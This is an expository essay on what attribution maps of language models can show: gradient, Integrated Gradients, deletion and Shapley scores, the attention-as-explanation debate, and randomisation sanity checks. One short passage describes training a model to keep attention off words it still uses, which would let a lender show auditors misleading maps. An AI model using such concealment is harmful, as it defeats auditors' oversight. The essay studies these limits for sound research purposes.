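# What attribution maps of language models can and cannot establish

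## What an attribution map is and what it might be taken to show

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each part of a model's input contributed to a chosen output. It is also called a saliency map, or a heatmap because software usually shows the scores as colour over the input, strongest where the score is highest. The technique spread through image recognition, where the parts are pixels. In a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers use the maps to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. Auditors and users want more from them, such as learning whether a model relied on an applicant's gender.

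A language model uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The surrounding program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A basic attribution map covers one such step. Given "The capital of France is", a model puts most of its probability on "Paris", and the map divides the credit for that probability among the input tokens. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, gives this example, with a high expected score for "France" and perhaps a fairly high one for "capital".

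Dividing credit among words is hard because words interact, and there is more than one defensible way to split a joint effect.

### Five ways to score a token

Let F(x) be the number to explain, for instance the probability of "Paris", where x is the whole input and xᵢ its i-th token. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, so a token can change by degrees even though a word cannot. The cheapest score exploits this. It is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the token:

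∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

A steep slope means that a tiny change to the numbers representing the token would change the output a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps for image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every pixel. For text, each of the numbers representing a token has its own slope, and software combines these slopes into one score by adding them up or taking their overall size.

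A close relative multiplies the slope by the input:

xᵢ × ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this product is weight times value, which is what a statistician would look at. Neural networks are not linear, and in them both scores can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of a function with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though the input alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

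Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along the way instead of only at the end. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", and it averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the entire change in the output. In general, the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) helps check whether it used enough points.

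Whoever computes the map has to choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Bau Lab lists other candidates in its notes (padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding, random text) and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

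Deletion needs no calculus. Run the model on the full input, run it again without token i, and take the difference:

F(x) − F(x without token i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, studied three sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. "Masterpiece" scored highest for two of the three classifiers. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them, so negative scores can help identify what confuses a classifier. For example, "revelatory" had a negative score in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review whose correct label was negative.

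Deletion tests a token only in the company of all the others. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing out the gains of a coalition, tests it in every company. Write v(S) for the output when only the tokens in the set S are present, and n for the number of tokens. Then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change that a token makes on arrival, over all orders of arrival. An exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations, about a million for a sentence of twenty tokens, and practical versions sample.

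Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into the mainstream of machine learning. They considered every explanation that consists of a constant plus a fixed amount for each input present, and proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The constant and the amounts must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get nothing. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. Most networks cannot accept an input with parts missing, so applying the method to them requires a definition of v(S). Lundberg and Lee average the output over the values that the missing inputs might have taken given the ones present. To make the computation feasible, they often assume that the inputs are independent, which is not true of words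 in a sentence.

Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims, and supply four sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class. Such theorems establish that only one method obeys certain rules for sharing credit, but not that those rules suit the question someone is asking. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because the smaller input sets the output. Shapley gives each input half. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

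### "Not good", worked by hand

A toy sentiment scorer handles four texts. It gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", +2 to "good" and −3 to "not good". The task is to explain the −3.

Deletion measures a word's effect as the score of the full phrase minus the score without that word. The full phrase, "not good", scores −3. Removing "not" leaves "good", which scores +2, so the effect of "not" is −3 − 2 = −5. Removing "good" leaves "not", which scores −1, so the effect of "good" is −3 − (−1) = −2.

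The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −1 (from 0 to −1), and "good" then changes it by −2 (from −1 to −3). If "good" is added first, it changes the score by +2 (from 0 to +2), and "not" then changes it by −5 (from +2 to −3). The averages are −3 for "not" and 0 for "good".

So "good" gets an attribution of zero, although removing it changes the output by two points. The zero is correct because it is the average of two real effects. The word raises the output by 2 when it stands alone and lowers it by 2 when it follows "not".

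The scorer gives "not" alone −1 and "good" alone +2, which sum to +1. It gives the two words together −3, so their combination contributes −4. Shapley values assign half of that −4 to each word. Deletion assigns all of it to each word, so the deletion effects add up to −7 rather than −3.

Integrated Gradients requires scores for partly present words, which the toy scorer doesn't have. The simplest way to add them is to represent "not" by a and "good" by b, let each vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and set F = −a + 2b − 4ab. This formula matches the toy scorer on all four texts, and the attributions can then be computed with basic calculus.

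| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and gradient times input, at the full phrase | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Deletion from the full phrase | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Shapley values | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline the empty text | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline "good" | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline "not" | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The last three rows use the same scorer, phrase and method, but the question changes with the baseline, because the phrase is compared with silence, with "good" or with "not". Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point with the product of two inputs in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". The dimmers are also an assumption, since a different rule for half-present words could shift points between "not" and "good"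 without changing the score of any actual text. In a real network, that rule is a result of training, and nobody chose it with explanation in mind.

### Deleting a token is an intervention

Advice on attribution often includes the warning that correlation is not causation, which describes the problem poorly. Bau Lab gives this warning in its notes and tells students to follow up a high score for "France" by changing the word to "Italy" and checking whether the model outputs "Rome". That test is sound advice, but the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best way to see why the warning is a poor description.

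In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association is about seeing, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. Intervention is about doing, such as doubling a shop's price to see what happens to sales. Old sales records cannot settle that question, because past prices rose for other reasons. Intervention is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone has set x rather than just observed it. Counterfactuals are about imagining how a particular case would have gone otherwise, such as whether a patient's headache would have gone away without aspirin, when the patient did take it and the headache did go away. They are written P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability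 that y would have happened had x happened, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

Observation alone does not settle what an action would do. Likewise, a trial of a drug on many people does not settle what would have happened to one of them without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this: data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels unanswered. A footnote makes an exception for fields such as Newtonian physics, where scientists have worked out the mechanisms themselves and can use them to compute any causal answer.

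A neural network on a computer resembles that exception more than it resembles a patient. Anyone who can run the model can run it again on the same text with one token removed and everything else unchanged. This is a true intervention on the input. It also answers a counterfactual about the single case, because the model produces the same probabilities for the same text every time, apart from rounding noise. (For text that the program has sampled at random, one must also hold the random draws fixed.) When the toy scorer goes from −3 to −1 without "good", the word's absence caused the change, and not some hidden third factor.

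Sarpong and Commey would disagree with part of this. They describe most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, as associational, and as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is right for questions about the world, such as whether a longer credit history makes borrowers repay. It is also right for Shapley values that replace removed words with words that usually accompany the remaining ones, because correlations in the data then affect the score. But it is wrong for questions about the function the model computes. A gradient is the exact effect of a vanishingly small change to an embedding, though its weakness is that any actual edit to a text is larger.

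Testing one change, then, usually doesn't establish what other changes would do, what happened inside the model, or what the model took the words to mean. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's levels to research on language models and illustrate this limit with an example about refusal. If researchers overwrite a model's internal activations and it begins to refuse requests, they have shown that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tried. They have not found *the* refusal mechanism, nor shown that the effect will survive a new kind of attack. Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than the rerun argument suggests, and hold that most can't be verified without further supervision. But they are referring to interventions that nobody has carried out, whereas the output of a deletion that somebody has carried out is on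 record.

### Four readings of one map

The Shapley map of "not good" assigns −3 to "not" and 0 to "good". A reader might draw four conclusions from this map, and they require very different evidence.

The most modest reading is a ranking, in which "not" mattered more than "good". This treats the map as a statistical heuristic, a score that is useful for ordering inputs but guarantees nothing about causes or meaning. It holds up well here, since five of the six rows in the table agree on the order. Methods agree less on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A ranking therefore has to be reported with its method, its baseline and the output it concerns, along with some evidence that it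 beats a random order, for instance that removing the top-ranked tokens changes the output more than removing random tokens. Such a ranking can reveal a problem even without a theory of how the network works. Sundararajan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which showed that something had gone wrong in training.

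A reader might instead take the map as a prediction of how editing the text would change the output. The zero would then mean that removing "good" has no effect, which is false. To support a claim about an edit's effect, an experimenter has to make the edit and report whether the token was deleted, masked or replaced, in which text, and for which output. The toy scorer's four values, for example, give no information about "not bad". There is also a proof that scores of this family can mislead about changes in much richer models. Deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the text is odd and not because the word mattered. Some methods therefore substitute plausible alternatives.

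Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how narrow a tested effect can be. They erased single dimensions of the word embeddings that feed a classifier and found that erasing dimension 31 of GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, did outsized damage on almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the classifier, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. Dimension 31 therefore mattered a great deal to the original classifier, but hardly affected how well a classifier could perform if trained without it. Both interventions were valid, but neither result could have been predicted from the other.

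A mechanism claim describes what happens inside the model, for example that some component detects "not" and reverses the value of the word after it. An attribution map doesn't help establish such a claim. Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for any two networks that return the same output for every input, however differently they are built. This is a sensible rule for sharing credit among inputs, but it means the scores cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function. The toy scorer would get the same map whether it was a formula with a term for the interaction of the two words or a table with four hand-typed entries. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between inputs or the "logic employed by the network". Supporting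 a mechanism claim requires changing internal components and observing the output. Even then, other components might do the same job, which is a problem of identifiability.

The strongest reading of the map is a semantic claim, that the model understood "not" as negation and lowered the phrase's score for that reason. The map does not establish this, because the typed-in table has no representation of negation and still yields −3 and 0. Evidence would have to come from phrases that negate "good" without using "not", such as "hardly good" and "far from good", and from phrases that use "not" without negating "good", such as "not only good". If a model handled all of these correctly, it would be reasonable to say that it treats negation as a general concept. Whether negation also exists as a distinct part inside the model is an ontological claim, which could be false even if the model handled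 every such phrase correctly.

Researchers move between these readings too easily. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers on model internals, with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely and without causal intent, so the figure measures how the field words its claims rather than how often they are wrong. Loose wording can still mislead readers outside the field, who have only the words to go on.

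### Faithful, plausible, auditable

An attribution map can be evaluated for plausibility or faithfulness, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what led the model to its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

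Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether a map looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the map. Measuring whether maps improve users' decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though every map was fabricated.

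A heatmap can be tested if it is treated as a claim. If it marks certain tokens as important, then erasing them should change the output, and erasing the rest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this reasoning assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It fails for a phrase as short as "not good", where the effect of "good" depends on "not". They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. In that spirit, calling a map faithful means saying that it passed a particular test, and the writer should name that test.

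Auditability is another separate property, and it belongs to the system and its circumstances rather than to the map. A system is auditable if an outsider can check its conduct against a stated standard, using evidence that others can reproduce. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability partly as a person's ability to audit a model from its structure alone. But some audits require no knowledge of structure. Suppose the standard is that an applicant's first name must not alter a lending decision. An auditor can swap the names in a thousand applications, run the model on both versions and publish the pairs, which measures the effect of the names without requiring any knowledge of mechanism or meaning.

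Other standards require more. A rule that a bank must not turn people down *because of* their ethnicity covers signs of ethnicity such as postcode and school, as well as name. A rule that the bank must tell them the reason for a refusal seems to presuppose that there is a reason and that somebody can find it. It is an open question which standards an auditor can check without claiming to know how the model reasons.

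## Attention weights and randomised networks: early tests of the maps

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested attribution maps in two ways. One was to substitute a completely different map and check whether the model's answer stayed the same. If it did, the original map was not the only possible account of that answer. The other was to replace the model's learned weights with random values and check whether the map changed. A map that stayed the same could not be showing what the model had learned. The early experiments used small models, but researchers were still refining the designs in 2025 and 2026.

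### Attention weights as a ready-made map

Attention is a component that lets a network draw more on some parts of its input than on others. In the text classifiers of the late 2010s, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word t. A small scoring function then rated every hidden state, and the network converted the ratings into positive weights αₜ that sum to 1. Finally it averaged the hidden states with these weights and computed its prediction from the average:

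prediction = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

Attention weights already look like an attribution map. Each word has one, they sum to 1, and the model computes them as part of making its prediction. Researchers often displayed them as heatmaps, assuming that heavily weighted words were responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

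They trained classifiers on ten English datasets. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

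Attention agreed only weakly with gradients and deletion. On long film reviews, its average τ was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On the hockey and baseball posts, both figures were close to 0.1. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other noticeably better than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence pairs. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. They suspect that the recurrent network weakens the correlation because its hidden state at one word can contain information from every other word. If so, a large weight at the position of "waste" may partly reflect other words in the text.

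### Different weights, same answer

To test whether the attention weights mattered to the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled them 100 times for each text without changing the hidden states. The prediction often barely changed, even for texts in which one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible.

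One of their examples is a hostile film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The trained model put its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, which means almost certainly negative. When they moved the attention to "was", the score stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second heatmap would have concluded that "was" caused the negative score.

The formula for the prediction explains how this can happen. Suppose only two positions in a text matter, and that θ · hₜ, the contribution a position would make with all the weight, is −5 at "waste" and −4.5 at "was". The values are close because the recurrent network has carried the negative sentiment along the sentence. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −4.95 and the prediction is 0.007. With the weights swapped, the average is −4.55 and the prediction is 0.010. But if the hidden state at "was" contributed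 0, the same swap would raise the prediction from 0.01 to 0.38. So moving the weights can barely change the prediction when several positions hold the same information. The diabetes task was a partial exception. Moving attention away from a few words did change the prediction for patients whom the model had classed as diabetic, probably because those words nearly determine the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead set new weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to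 preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that finding a second explanation invalidates the first, writing that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

They supported this with experiments. When they gave all words equal attention weights, F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) hardly fell on the news-topic task, from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Attention can't explain much about a model that does about as well without it, so they dropped the two news datasets. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention maps differed considerably from run to run, so finding an alternative map for these patients is less remarkable.

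In their most demanding experiment, they trained an entire second model to imitate the first one's predictions while shifting its attention weights away from the first one's. A single set of parameters had to work for every text. On all four remaining datasets, they found models that matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, although the predictions usually differed more from the original's than in the text-by-text search. These models answer their own objection that nobody had exhibited an actual model with the alternative weights.

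They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. On short ones, the scores were 0.824, 0.812 and 0.592. The imitator's weights did beat equal weights on the two medical tasks, diabetes and anaemia, and on anaemia they did as well as the originals. These results are good evidence that the original attention weights rank words by how useful they are for the task, but weaker evidence about what drove the original model, because the scores come from a different network.

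The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of imitator for question answering and sentence-pair tasks, but the method did not produce different attention. Two-way classification may be the easiest case because the imitator has only one number to preserve.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that several explanations might be plausible at once, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their imitator models should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one true, faithful interpretation. Auditors also have to worry about deliberate manipulation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a critique of attention as explanation, describes a training method that reduces the attention on a chosen list of "impermissible"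 words while the model demonstrably still uses them. A lender could train a model this way and show an auditor maps with almost no weight on gender, even though the model still used it.

### Is overwriting the weights a fair test?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, approached the dispute from the philosophy of science, using James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. Finding that out requires a surgical intervention, which changes the supposed cause while holding the other relevant causes fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, isolating the direct effect requires holding B fixed.

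They argue that nobody can do this with attention, because the weights are a late stage in a large system and the earlier layers that produce them also affect the output in other ways. They conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations at all, and call the apparent ones "causal fake news". On this view, Jain and Wallace were right that attention is not explanation, but their argument for it was wrong.

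The argument is only partly right. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed. In these classifiers the weights can affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the hidden states, so this is a good way to find out what the prediction would have been under other weights. It is the wrong way to find out whether a word mattered. That requires changing the word itself, because a word affects the prediction through the hidden states as well as through the weights.

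Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations. One of their examples is the mathematical explanation of why nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which appeals to the structure of a graph. The arithmetic of "waste" and "was" is roughly that sort of explanation, because it explains, without following any particular computation, why the weights are free to vary. But language researchers seem to have little reason to give up causal questions, since they can rerun the model as often as they like.

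Neither side's results carry over directly to current language models. The classifiers in the debate had one attention layer, so they produced one map per text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) lists the dimensions of several generative models. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention units each, so it computes 144 sets of weights for every token. A version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters computes 672. Anyone who shows "the attention map" of such a model has picked one of these sets or averaged over them, and should say which.

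### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the input fixed and replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. The parameters hold what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change substantially.

They ran their main tests on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They replaced its parameters with random values in 17 stages, working from the output towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

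Plain gradients passed, since their maps changed as more of the network was randomised. GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image), also passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its map for an image of a bird looked almost the same when every parameter was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

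With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the sizes of the scores kept much of their original order. But the signs were scrambled, and when they were included, the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score would therefore hide most of the change.

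In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradients again changed considerably, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated Gradients also preserved enough of the digit's shape that an analyst judging by eye might have mistaken the map for a legitimate one. This matters in medicine, because a map of a CT scan that looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

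### What a random network keeps

The maps of a trained and a random network should look somewhat alike, partly because both depend on the input. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so in an image of a digit on a black background, the background pixels have value 0 and score 0 whatever the network has learned. The map from a random network therefore looks like a speckled copy of the digit. Similarly, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros multiplies by the word's embedding, so a word with a small embedding tends to get a small score even if the layers above it are random. If unimportant words do tend to have small embeddings, as Sundararajan and colleagues argued, some of the map's plausibility comes from the embeddings rather than from the rest of the network.

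A network's architecture also contributes to the map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network made of a single random 3 × 3 filter, a rule that sets negative results to zero, and a sum. The slope at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring results are positive. It is constant across a uniform patch of the image, where those results are all alike, and changes at an edge, where they differ. The map therefore traces edges although the network has learned nothing. Some published maps looked strikingly like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model. Viewers easily mistake such a map for an explanation because the edges it traces outline the object in the image, such as a bird.

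A trained network's architecture partly determines what it does. A feature that also appears in the random network's map may therefore still be accurate, but it can't count as evidence of learning.

The result of the test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and differed from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. When a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained and a random network can differ much less.

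Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied randomisation tests to text classifiers built on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One test compared two models that differed only in their random starting values, so their explanations should have agreed. The other compared a trained model with a random one, so their explanations should have differed. The paper reports "surprising deviations from expected behavior" in both tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomising can also affect the result, so a report of a passed test should include how the random parameters were drawn.

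Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, which is right for maps offered as evidence of what a model learned. For example, a program could turn a model's parameters into a long code number and use the digits to colour the words. It would pass the checks because any change to the parameters would change the colouring, but the colours would be meaningless.

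Methods can also be designed to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a handwritten 3 disappears from the map when the network has been trained on randomised data. This removes a misleading picture, but it does not establish that the map of a properly trained network marks the right pixels.

### A random BERT reads film reviews

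In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) found apparent signs of sentiment in a randomised language model. They replaced all the parameters of BERT, a model from 2018, with random values, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations at each layer over all the tokens of a sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the sentence was labelled positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier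 trained to predict sentiment from the activations, also did better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

This was a test of activations, but the lesson also applies to token maps. Some of the correlations are due to chance, since one test in twenty comes out positive at the 5% level even when there is no real effect. The probe probably succeeded because a random BERT still assigns every word its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on which words the sentence contains. A probe trained on the correct labels can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with a negative label. The information was in the activations, but it came from the text, and the probe learned how it related to the labels.

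Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. One picks a number T that measures how good the explanation is, computes it for the trained network, and computes it again for B random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

For a probe, T can be its accuracy. For an attribution map, they suggest using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions, though their experiments use only probes.

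One test compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 20 random versions of it, using 1,000 sentences from reviews. The sentiment probes clearly beat random guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the probes on the random networks on any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes on the middle layers did significantly beat those on the random networks, so the test can confirm a finding as well as reject one.

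BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the failure on this test. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the p-value exceeds 0.05 if even one random network does as well as the trained one. More random networks would give a more precise p-value. In the later layers, the trained network did show a rising advantage over the random ones.

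Researchers also have to decide which parts of the network to randomise. In a test of whether a small model encodes where places are, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, because the embeddings already contain some geography. The trained model's final layers still did better than this stricter baseline, which isolates what the layers above the embeddings add. Even so, Méloux and colleagues call eliminating dead-salmon results "a very low bar", because many incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence from a trained network.

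### Randomising the words instead

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) leave the network intact and randomise the explanation. They test whether the words a map ranks highest support the prediction better than words drawn at random.

In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. The attention map picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and these words alone score 0.72, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the original effect. The procedure then scores 50 random sets of the same number of tokens in the same way. If the map's choice beats 46 of the 50, its win rate is 92%. A useless map should win about half the time. Because the random sets also produce strange, truncated text, the comparison controls for much of the damage that deletion does to any input.

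Basu and Chakraborty also repeat the test, replacing the remaining tokens instead of deleting them. The replacements are passages from other examples, with words that reveal the label filtered out. The prediction can then depend on other text as well as the highlighted words. In the film example, the win rate falls from 92% to 44%.

The tests covered seven open language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, keeping the top 20% of tokens. The attention maps were averaged over all layers and attention heads. The results below are for long film reviews and for sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

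| Model, task and map | Win rate, other words deleted | Win rate, other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence pairs, gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

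The first row would count as a success or a failure depending on what happened to the other words. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness has no single value and that researchers should report both figures.

With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and map. Basu and Chakraborty call these maps anti-faithful, meaning worse than random. The term fits some individual cases, such as the film example, where Llama 3.1's gradient map ranked "a" above all the adjectives and lost to every random set. But the total exaggerates the problem, and a fairer reading is that many maps were no better than random and a few were worse. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and only two were below 40%.

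Fourteen of those 18 were gradient maps. On short film reviews, attention beat gradients in all seven models when the other words were deleted, though most of its win rates were modest and fell close to 50% when the words were replaced instead. In the older debate, Jain and Wallace had treated attention's disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention, while warning that gradients were not the truth either. In these newer models, averaged attention often ranks words better than the gradient does, but neither is reliable enough to use without a check.

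The same test gave worse results on BERT. On three of five datasets, none of the four methods significantly beat random words on any example, and Integrated Gradients never did so on any of the five. This may partly be an artefact of the statistics. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Basu and Chakraborty correct for testing many examples at once, and if they did so across the 500 examples of a dataset, at least 50 would have to beat every random set before any could count as significant. The reported rate could then be 0% even if the true rate were several per cent.

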